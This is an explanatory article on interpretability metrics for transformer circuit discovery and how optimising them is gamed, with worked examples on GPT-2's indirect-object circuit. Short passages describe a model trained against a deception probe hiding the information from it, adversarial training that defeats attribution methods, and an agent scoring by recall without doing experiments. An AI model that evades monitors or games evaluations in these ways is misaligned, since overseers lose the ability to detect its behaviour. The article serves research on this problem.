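# Optimising interpretability metrics as training targets, and how such metrics are gamed

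## What it means to optimise an interpretability metric

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but doesn't produce a description of what they jointly compute. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which parts of the network do what and how their results combine. A wrong explanation can look very like a right one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points to several explanations that seemed convincing and later turned out to be false.

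Researchers therefore score their explanations. An interpretability metric is a number that measures how well an explanation matches what the network does, or how much some part of the network matters to its output. At first the metric is used to evaluate finished work. It becomes a target when a person or a program produces many candidates and keeps the ones that score best, which is enough to count as optimising it. A search that removes one connection at a time does this, and so does gradient descent, which trains networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights. The worry is metric gaming, in which the score rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure. This can happen without any intent, because a search that selects on score alone will keep errors that score well along with real improvements.

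### A transformer as a graph

Language models such as GPT-2 predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. They are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to what it received, which makes the model easier to take apart. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, the sum of the original token vectors and everything the layers have added so far, the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself; information passes between layers through what they write to it and read from it.

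Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, a plain block of artificial neurons) transform the information at each position separately. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that each adds its result independently, so one can treat each head as a separate component. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, which a standard formula turns into probabilities.

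GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers, with 12 attention heads and one MLP in each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds the token input and the logits to get a graph of 158 nodes. The graph has far more edges than nodes because the residual stream carries each output to every later component. Each head also takes in information through its query and key, which determine the positions it attends to, and its value, which determines what it copies from them. If these three channels count as separate inputs, the heads in the last layer alone have 36 inputs with 144 possible senders each, or 5,184 edges, and the whole graph has roughly 32,000.

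Much of the work on this graph uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The natural next word is "John", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small predicts this. Some attention heads detect that "Mary" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name. Including supporting heads, their explanation involves 26 heads. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 in the full model (odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the answer is a single token, the sentence templates vary in controlled ways, and there is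 an existing explanation to compare with.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they say produces one behaviour of the model.

### Switching parts off, and reading them

Ablation tests whether a component matters by switching it off. Researchers set the component's output to zero, to an average, or to its value on some other input, and the resulting change in the model's output gives a causal importance score. The score depends on which replacement they choose.

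Activation patching makes the comparison sharper by swapping values between two runs. The clean input is the sentence above. In the corrupted input, John does the giving, so the right answer becomes "Mary". We run the model on both and store every component's output, then rerun the clean sentence with one head's output replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the prediction shifts towards "Mary", the head was carrying something the model needs for the right answer. We can also put a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that head alone is enough to bring "John" back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and uses a small worked example to show that they can give different results. In the example, two words and an attention head feed a single neuron. Corrupting any one of them breaks the behaviour, but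 restoring the neuron alone repairs it.

Redundancy also makes a low importance score weak evidence that a component has no part in the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do not move the name began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers.

Two other instruments read activations without intervening on them. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. One could train a probe on the stream at the last word of the sentence to predict whether the right answer is the earlier or the later of the two names. High accuracy would show that the information is present, but not that GPT-2 uses it, since probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations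 as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as "this name has appeared before".

### Faithfulness

Suppose someone proposes a circuit for the sentence about the drink. To test it, run the model on the clean sentence, leave the circuit alone, and overwrite every edge outside it with the value from the corrupted run. A good circuit should still predict what the full model predicts. The usual measure of the gap is the KL divergence. If the full model gives a token the probability p and the circuit gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. Khadka rescales it into a faithfulness score:

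f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

Here KL is the divergence between the full model and the circuit, and KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is removed, including those in the circuit. The score f is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an empty circuit, and negative for a circuit that does worse than an empty one.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Lump the vocabulary into three outcomes:

| Next word | Full model | Circuit | Every edge cut |
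|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mary | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| anything else | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With every edge cut, the logits receive nothing but corrupted values, so the last column is just the model's prediction for the other sentence. For the circuit,

KL = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.40) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.40) ≈ 0.112 − 0.069 + 0 ≈ 0.042.

For the empty circuit,

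KL_cut = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.10) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.50) + 0 ≈ 0.805 − 0.161 ≈ 0.644.

So f = 1 − 0.042/0.644 ≈ 0.93. The circuit recovers most of the full model's prediction, though it assigns "John" a lower probability than the full model does.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness differently, by comparing average logit differences. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance. The two measures can score the same circuit very differently. A circuit that gave "John" a probability of 0.80, "Mary" 0.05 and everything else 0.15 would have a logit difference well above the full model's, which looks like success if the aim is simply a high number. Its f would be only about 0.65, because the KL divergence penalises every departure from the model, including departures towards the right answer.

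### The score and what it stands for

The goal of optimising an interpretability metric is usually a true explanation. In some applications the goal is a well-behaved model, and the metric is used to detect some internal sign of bad behaviour. Researchers can't measure either goal directly, so they measure a proxy, which can fail to track the goal even when nobody is optimising the score.

Wang and colleagues give a toy case. A model contains two identical circuits, and either is enough to produce the answer. Find one of them and the faithfulness is perfect, but the explanation leaves out half of what the model does. They also had a real case. A naive version of their circuit, without the backup heads and without the heads that push against the right name, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the fuller circuit's 0.46. But when they knocked out random sets of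 heads from both the naive circuit and the model, the two soon behaved differently, while the fuller circuit held up. Anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have taken the worse account. (The fuller one is not safe either: a search for the most damaging knockouts found gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference.)

Optimising a metric widens the gap between it and the goal it stands for, an effect known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In the paper's set-up, each possible state s has a goal value G(s), which nobody can compute, and a computable metric M(s). The optimiser keeps the states for which M(s) reaches some threshold c. This describes a search for circuits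 if the states are candidate explanations, G is how true an explanation is, and M is its faithfulness. The paper distinguishes four ways in which this kind of optimisation can fail.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary noise in the metric. If M = G + noise, selecting the highest M selects for both high G and lucky noise. When G and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores two units above average on M is expected to be only one unit above average in G. This affects every inexact metric. In circuit discovery, Khadka reports from earlier work that fast gradient-based estimates of an edge's importance correlate only weakly with its true causal effect. Some edges therefore rank near the top because of estimation error.

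*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. That relationship may always have been an approximation that fails far from familiar cases, or a different relationship may hold at the extremes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes an early version of its search that maximised the logit difference on the indirect-object task. The search passed through a subgraph that scored 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the model. Above the model's own score, a higher score meant a poorer copy of the model.

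In *causal* Goodhart, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't change what the students have learned. In interpretability, a patch can similarly succeed because of an effect that the patch itself creates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching along a direction in activation space can change the output as intended even when that direction combines two unrelated ones, one that distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output and another that does affect the output.

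*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party that has its own goals and knows or anticipates the metric. According to Sharkey and colleagues, an adversary can train a model so that an attribution method, which is meant to show which inputs mattered, shows whatever the adversary wants.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds often occur together. Telling them apart is still useful because they have different remedies. For example, a more accurate estimate reduces regressional error but does not correct a grade that somebody has altered.

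### Where the optimisation acts

A score can drive four quite different things, and the damage depends on which.

An interpretability metric can guide a search over circuits. ACDC, an algorithm from Conmy and colleagues, starts from the whole graph, tests edges one at a time, and deletes an edge if removing it raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. On sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which human researchers had already identified. The result still depends on the metric. A search that maximises the logit difference removes heads that push against the right answer, because they lower performance on the task, even though they are part of how GPT-2 small works.

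One can also optimise an agent or explainer. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a policy to prune the graph, with a reward that combines faithfulness and small size. An interpretability agent in the wider sense is an AI system that chooses and runs experiments on another model to explain it, and such a system has more ways to score well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the heads of the indirect-object circuit and cites the published account and tutorials. The answer wrongly credits the account to Anthropic; the researchers were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. If the score measures agreement with the published circuit, an agent can score well by recalling that circuit without running any experiments.

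The optimisation may instead shape a decomposition, a way of dividing the model's activations or weights into parts. Training a sparse autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, on the assumption that a sparser description is easier to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when sparsity is optimised strongly enough. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with "e" and another for "elephant". The word "elephant" should activate both. Activating only the elephant feature is sparser, but the other feature then represents a stranger category, words that begin with "e" except "elephant".

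Finally, developers can use the score to train the studied model itself. They might reward the model for having activations that are easy to interpret, or penalise it whenever a probe detects deception. The optimiser then changes the weights that the explanation is meant to describe.

That difference matters most. When a search, an agent or a decomposition is being optimised, the studied model stays frozen. GPT-2 small handles sentences about John and Mary the same way before and after. The explanation may be wrong, perhaps badly, but anyone can still test it against the unchanged model with a held-out check, which remains informative because it was not used in the optimisation. Khadka recognises that a circuit may reach high faithfulness as an artefact of the reward, and so checks whether it contains the heads that people had found by hand, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and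 whether a random circuit of the same size performs as well. If the circuit fails, researchers can discard it and lose only some computing time.

Training the model on the score removes this safeguard. With the deception probe, gradient descent can lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive, but it can lower it just as far by moving the relevant information into a form that the probe does not detect. Something similar has already happened in a milder setting, without a probe or deception. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train models towards interpretable activations let superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, "sneak through". Researchers disagree about whether training on a model's internals can ever be worth the risk. The risk extends beyond one explanation, because the same tool may also fail when someone later uses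 it to check a model that has changed in this way.

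## Choosing a causal importance score and searching for a circuit with it

To give a component a causal importance score, a researcher must decide what to replace its output with, whether to intervene on whole components or single connections, how to measure the change in the model's answer, and which run to start from. Each decision has several reasonable options. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the settings of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same. The settings matter even more when a search optimises the score, because they determine which circuit scores best.

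### What to remove, and what to put in its place

Zero ablation deletes everything a component writes, including parts unrelated to the behaviour under study. Zero is also an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received from that component in training, so some of the damage can come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

Mean ablation and resampling (using the value from another prompt, as in activation patching) delete only what varies from prompt to prompt. In the sentences about John and Mary, a name always comes next, so these methods keep the signal that a name is due and remove the signal for *which* name. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that decision as given.

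Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, arguing that an average, like zero, can be far from anything the model would produce. But resampling also adds information, since the other prompt has its own answer, and it requires a matched corrupted prompt for every clean one. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper presenting a software toolkit for this work, the difficulty of constructing these pairs has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

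Replacing a node's output changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing an edge changes what only one particular component receives, so replacing edges can test a claim about how components are connected. Researchers could also replace whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Miller and colleagues hold that the test should match the claim. Wang and colleagues had described their indirect-object circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads, which are nodes.

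The choice between logit difference and KL divergence also changes which behaviour the circuit has to reproduce. Suppose a head raises the logits of "John" and "Mary" by two each. Removing it leaves their difference unchanged, so the head scores zero on logit difference. But the head may be why the model predicts a name at all. If so, removing it increases the KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary. However, KL divergence also penalises a circuit for failing to reproduce predictions that the researchers did not set out to explain.

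Finally, a researcher can start from the clean run and corrupt parts of it, or start from the corrupted run and restore parts of it, and can do either to the circuit or to everything else:

| Start from | Change | If the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| clean run | corrupt the circuit | the behaviour disappears |
| clean run | corrupt everything else | the behaviour stays |
| corrupted run | restore the circuit | the behaviour returns |
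| corrupted run | restore everything else | the behaviour stays absent |

Researchers have measured a circuit's faithfulness both by corrupting everything outside it and by restoring its components in a corrupted run. The first method is stricter because it overwrites every edge outside the circuit. In the second, clean information can still travel onwards from the restored components through those edges.

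### How far the settings move a published score

Miller and colleagues re-tested the indirect-object circuit under different settings. The original score of 87% came from replacing each head's output with its mean at each token position. When they instead ablated edges at specific positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads, not for edges. Scores also fell when the test stopped distinguishing between token positions.

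Even smaller details affected the score. It was higher for sentences in which the giver's name comes first than for those in which it comes second, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. It also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Dividing first gives the average of 75% and 500%, about 288%. Dividing first also produced substantially higher figures on the real prompts, a few of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit's logit difference is far above or below the model's.

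Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. One belongs to a four-layer model that fills in parameter names in the description of a Python function (the "Docstring" task). When edges were ablated, this circuit scored much better with mean values than with resampled ones. The other concerns how Pythia 2.8B, a larger language model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating that entire model leaves accuracy at about 33%, the rate of guessing. Resampling the entire model gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from another sport, and the circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This score doesn't refute the researchers' finding, since they only wanted to locate where the recall happens, but it would have looked like total failure to anyone who didn't know which ablation method was used.

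Even someone who knows a model's whole algorithm can't name the best circuit before choosing an ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that were "x". One of the model's edges is used only for information about each token's position. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so resampling preserves them and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation removes them, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and found that their search methods, which used resampling, didn't fully recover that circuit. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to the one that resampling requires, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

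### Where single removals mislead

Settling on an ablation still leaves the question of what to remove at the same time. Suppose that heads A and B can each produce a behaviour alone, and that the full model scores 4.0 on it:

| Heads removed | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | – |
| A | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | 4.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 3.8 |

Each of the two heads has an importance of zero when scored alone. A researcher who discards everything that scores zero will discard both, and the behaviour will collapse. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small come close to this case.

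Testing pairs would expose the redundancy, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and roughly 500 million pairs of edges, and the test would still fail if a third head could do the same job. Restoring one head at a time takes fewer runs. With both heads ablated, restoring A alone raises the score from 0.2 to 4.0, which gives A an importance of 3.8, and B gets the same. This method overcounts, because the two importances add up to 7.6 when the heads together account for only 3.8. A fairer figure averages a head's effect with the other one present (0) and absent (3.8), which gives each head 1.9. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, and computing it for more than a handful of components takes a great many runs.

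Now suppose that removing a third head, C, cuts the score from 4.0 to 1.0, a fall of 75%. Measured by single removals, C is the most important of the three heads. But suppose that removing C also damages nearly everything else the model does, lowering performance on a set of unrelated tasks by 70% on average. C may supply something that all later layers need, in which case the 75% fall is little evidence that C has a specific role in our behaviour. Subtracting the general damage leaves C with 5 points. Removing A and B together cuts the score by 95%, and if performance on unrelated tasks falls by only 1%, the pair keeps 94 points.

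A search that maximised raw damage would collect heads like C. Subtracting the damage to unrelated tasks helps avoid this, but it can also underrate a head that is a real part of this behaviour and of many others. The corrected score measures what is special to a behaviour, which may leave out some of what the model uses to produce it. The score also depends on which unrelated tasks are chosen. If none of them needs C, its score goes back to 75. Mean ablation and resampling sometimes lower the scores of heads like C without any subtraction. If C writes the same constant on every prompt, its replacement equals its original output, so its importance is zero.

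### ACDC: pruning one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, deals with joint effects by making its deletions one after another. It works as follows:

1. Take the whole graph G as the current circuit H, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn. Overwrite the edge with its value from the corrupted run, keep all earlier deletions in force, and run the prompts.
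3. Delete the edge for good if KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ, where τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. Otherwise put it back.
4. When no edges are left to test, return H.

The rule compares each candidate with the current circuit, not with the full model. ACDC therefore never minimises an overall objective, and small increases in divergence can add up. With τ = 0.01 and 30,000 deletions, the rule alone would permit a total divergence of up to 300, compared with 0.644 for the empty circuit in the earlier worked example. Real runs don't approach that limit, but τ doesn't guarantee a faithful result.

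ACDC avoids the worst error on the redundant heads, which would be to delete both. It deletes the first head it reaches because doing so changes nothing, then keeps the other because deleting both would hurt performance. As in Wang and colleagues' toy case, it keeps only one of the two, and which one depends on the search order. Conmy and colleagues search from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and report one case in which the order changed their results. They also found the algorithm sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and metric. It did well on the Docstring task with that task's own metric, but on the indirect-object task it did worse with the logit difference than with KL.

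ACDC is also slow. It needs a separate run over the prompts for each edge, which means about 32,000 runs on GPT-2 small for every threshold tried.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate from calculus. Let L be the metric, and let e be the activation that an edge carries. For a small change in e, the metric moves by the size of the change times the slope:

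L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the slope measured on the clean run. The importance of the edge is then the absolute value of the second term, |(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e|. One clean and one corrupted run supply all the activations. One backward pass, the step that computes gradients in ordinary training, supplies all the slopes. Because a component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote, one slope at that input serves every edge that leads into it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) sorts the edges by this score and keeps the top k.

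Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits that people had found by hand. EAP identified the edges better than ACDC on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL did better on the third. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the quantity that ACDC measures, and does so poorly. On the Docstring task, the estimated and measured effects of edges had an R² of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. The estimates were also roughly twice the measured effects. Syed and colleagues found that this happened for the outlying edges because the metric changes quickly near the clean value and then levels off, so a straight line from the clean point overshoots.

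EAP can't use the KL divergence in this form. The divergence between the full model and itself is zero, which is its minimum, so its slope there is also zero and every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. They also found that running EAP first and then ACDC on the smaller graph it leaves improved on EAP alone, and they recommend that order. EAP did well in their tests, but they concede that hand-found circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy measure of success.

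The redundant heads show a failure in the other direction. A formula that reproduces the table above is

L = 0.2 + 3.8 × min(a + b, 1)

where a and b are 1 when heads A and B work normally and 0 when someone ablates them. On the clean run a + b = 2. A small change in either leaves the minimum at 1, the slope is zero, and EAP scores both heads at zero, just as single removals did.

Integrated gradients help here. Instead of one slope at the clean point, EAP-IG averages the slopes at several points on the way from the corrupted value a′ to the clean value a. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, describe it in roughly this form:

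score = (a − a′) · (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂a, with the slopes taken at a′ + (z/Z)(a − a′) for z = 1, …, Z

Here m is the metric and Z is the number of steps, usually five. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations from corrupted to clean, one layer at a time. EAP-IG-inputs moves only the token embeddings, and the network computes everything above them, which takes fewer runs.

Suppose that under EAP-IG-inputs a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The metric's slope with respect to each head is 3.8 until both reach 0.5, and zero after that. The average slope is 1.9, so each head scores 1.9. This matches the Shapley value calculated earlier, with a tiny fraction of the computation. With only five steps, the estimate is less accurate, at 1.52. In this example, the approximation is more informative than exact removal of single heads. But the match with the Shapley value depends on the two heads rising together,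 which isn't guaranteed in a real model. The intermediate inputs are also blends of two sentences, so they don't correspond to any text the model has processed.

### Learning a mask

Attribution scores each edge as though the others will stay. A learned mask considers them together. Every component or edge i gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model runs on a blend, mᵢ × clean value + (1 − mᵢ) × corrupted value. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers at once to minimise

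KL(full model, masked model) + λ × Σ mᵢ

The first term keeps the output close to the model's, and the second pushes the mask towards zero. λ sets their relative weight. After training, rounding each mᵢ to 0 or 1 gives the circuit. Subnetwork probing originally searched for parts of a model from which a probe could decode linguistic information. To adapt it for finding circuits, Conmy and colleagues removed the probe, changed the training metric to KL, and blended with corrupted values instead of zeros.

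Rounding is the weak point. In the formula for the redundant heads, a = b = 0.5 gives the full score of 4.0, with the same sparsity penalty as keeping A whole and dropping B. Gradient descent can therefore settle on a network that keeps part of each head, which doesn't correspond to any circuit. If the mask settles at 0.49 for each head, the score is still 3.92, but rounding then removes both heads and the score drops to 0.2.

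Uniform gradient sampling, the learned mask that Mueller and colleagues tested, reduces this problem by treating each number as a probability and setting most edges fully on or fully off at each training step. With both heads at one half, about one step in seven switches both off, so splitting the work between two half-kept heads now hurts performance during training. Edge pruning also learns a parameter for every edge. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025) describe it as slower but more precise than attribution, and report that one team started it from EAP-IG scores to make it converge sooner. Mueller and colleagues couldn't fit uniform gradient sampling for the larger models in the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor. Khadka has compared the trained pruning policy with ACDC and EAP-IG.

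### Two measures of a good circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares such methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. An entrant submits either a score for every edge or nine circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph. The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

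f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Khadka's KL score can't rise above 1, but this one can, because a circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the model does.

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task. Others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that hurt. The benchmark gives each aim its own measure, computed over the whole range of circuit sizes, with k as the share of edges kept:

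CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method's circuits perform, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so zero is best. A method whose circuits have f = 2 at every size gets a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1, while one whose circuits match the model exactly gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. In GPT-2 small, optimising CPR therefore favours leaving out the heads that push against the right name, while optimising CMD favours keeping them.

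The table gives scores for the indirect-object task on held-out test prompts. The first five rows come from Mueller and colleagues, and the last three come from the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues report on.

| Method | GPT-2 CPR | GPT-2 CMD | Qwen-2.5 CPR | Qwen-2.5 CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, edge by edge | 2.39 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
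| EAP | 1.26 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Whole-path scoring | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

EAP-IG-inputs scores well on both CPR and CMD on GPT-2, but with different circuits. Mueller and colleagues build two sets of circuits from the same edge scores. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest values, which gives circuits that outperform the model, while for CMD they keep those with the largest absolute values, which gives circuits that imitate it. No single set could earn both scores, because CMD is by definition at least the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 1.89 implies a CMD of at least 0.89.

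Among the original methods, EAP-IG-inputs did best on average by both measures. The learned mask came close to it on CMD and had a CPR near 1, as expected, since it is trained to make the circuit resemble the model. Exact patching did very well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen. It did worst of all on a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often a true circuit edge outranked another edge, and exact patching scored 0.28, against 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for EAP-IG-activations. They suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together, as with heads A and B.

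In the competition, three teams entered eight methods. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of EAP, both forms of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, and achieved the strongest CPR. The improved edge selection method, from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputes attribution scores on resampled sets of prompts and drops edges whose sign keeps changing. It also reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the most positive scores, and chooses edges with an integer linear programme instead of greedily. Arad and colleagues call its CMD scores especially strong, though scores of 0.01 or 0.02 leave little room for improvement on this task. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, its CMD was worse than that of EAP-IG-inputs (0.45 against 0.14). Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the best method seems to depend on the metric.

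Results from different papers are hard to combine even when the papers use the benchmark's measures. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduces a method that performs about as well as EAP-IG-inputs. For EAP-IG-inputs on the indirect-object task with GPT-2, the paper reports a CPR of 0.97, about half the figure in the table, but the same CMD of 0.03. The two numbers add up to 1, as they would if both came from a single set of circuits chosen to resemble the full model.

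The benchmark's private test prompts contain names and objects that appear in none of the public ones, so an entrant can't win by fitting particular sentences. But the choice of ablation still affects the scores. All the tests use resampling, and methods that search with resampling score best. On GPT-2, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it searches with resampled values and 0.27 when it searches with means. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because searching with resampling resembles the test.

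The circuit with the better score can still do worse on new prompts. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned edge mask had produced for pretrained language models. They scored each circuit by KL on one set of prompts and then tested it on new ones, in most tasks by how often its answer matched the full model's. With resampling, the circuit with the better KL did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. EAP-IG had the highest rate, but its circuits are mostly good and hard to tell apart, and choosing the wrong one lowered performance by about one percentage point on average.

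Changing the metric made little difference. Across the four methods, the rate was 18.0% for KL and 16.4% for the logit difference. Changing the ablation mattered more. With KL, the rate rose to 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation. The comparison favours resampling because the check on new prompts also uses resampled runs, but that can't explain the errors under resampling.

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replaced signals. The components inside a circuit still compute, but on altered inputs, and one circuit may tolerate the alteration better than another for reasons unrelated to how the intact model works. When they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits for 100 persistent errors, the better circuit got the better score in 96 cases. In their tests, the published Docstring circuit, which earlier studies had used as ground truth,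 gave the model's own answer only 34% of the time, and circuits from the learned edge mask averaged 37%.

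## Training an agent to find circuits, with the score as its reward

Every method so far starts again for each new behaviour. ACDC uses thousands of runs on the sentences about John and Mary, and none of that work helps with the sentences about wars and dates. In *MechRL*, Khadka tries to use reinforcement learning to train a program on some behaviours so that it can find circuits for others. The program, called a policy, chooses actions one after another and receives a number, the reward, for what they achieve. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Since the reward here is a causal score, the policy can learn to exploit any flaw in that score.

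### Rewarding damage, or rewarding what survives

The first version of Khadka's paper rewards an agent for finding parts the model needs for the task, while the revised version rewards it for finding a small set of parts that is enough without the rest. In the first version, the agent picks from the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Its reward is how much removing the chosen heads harms performance on the task, minus how much it harms the model's general prediction. The subtraction discourages the agent from picking heads like C in the previous section, which nearly everything depends on. In the revised version, the agent prunes edges and is rewarded for shrinking the circuit while the remaining edges still reproduce the full model's output.

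The damage reward and the pruning reward can favour different sets. With the redundant heads A and B, the damage reward is highest for a set that contains both, while the pruning reward is highest for a circuit with just one. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs the set with both heads. The circuit with one head is a shorter account of how the behaviour can arise, but it leaves out the backup.

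The damage reward gives reinforcement learning an advantage over a greedy search. A greedy search stops if removing A alone or B alone brings no gain. A policy trained on an episode's total reward can learn to take a step that brings no immediate reward but makes a later one possible.

### The revised agent, step by step

GPT-2 small has 32,000 edges, too many for the agent to choose among, so Khadka first scores them all with EAP-IG and then lets the agent choose from the top 3,000.

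The agent receives 16 numbers for each of these edges, including its EAP-IG score and rank, the layers it connects, and whether it feeds a head's query, key or value. It also receives 7 numbers for each component, such as its layer and how many candidate edges leave it, and 6 that track progress, including the current faithfulness f and the share of edges still present. It doesn't receive the prompts or GPT-2's activations, so it can only learn general pruning rules, such as removing late edges with weak scores, and can't adapt them to the content of a particular sentence.

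At each step the agent cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, GPT-2 runs with the remaining ones, and the agent receives the new f. An episode lasts up to 150 steps. The reward for a step is the change in a quantity called the potential:

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

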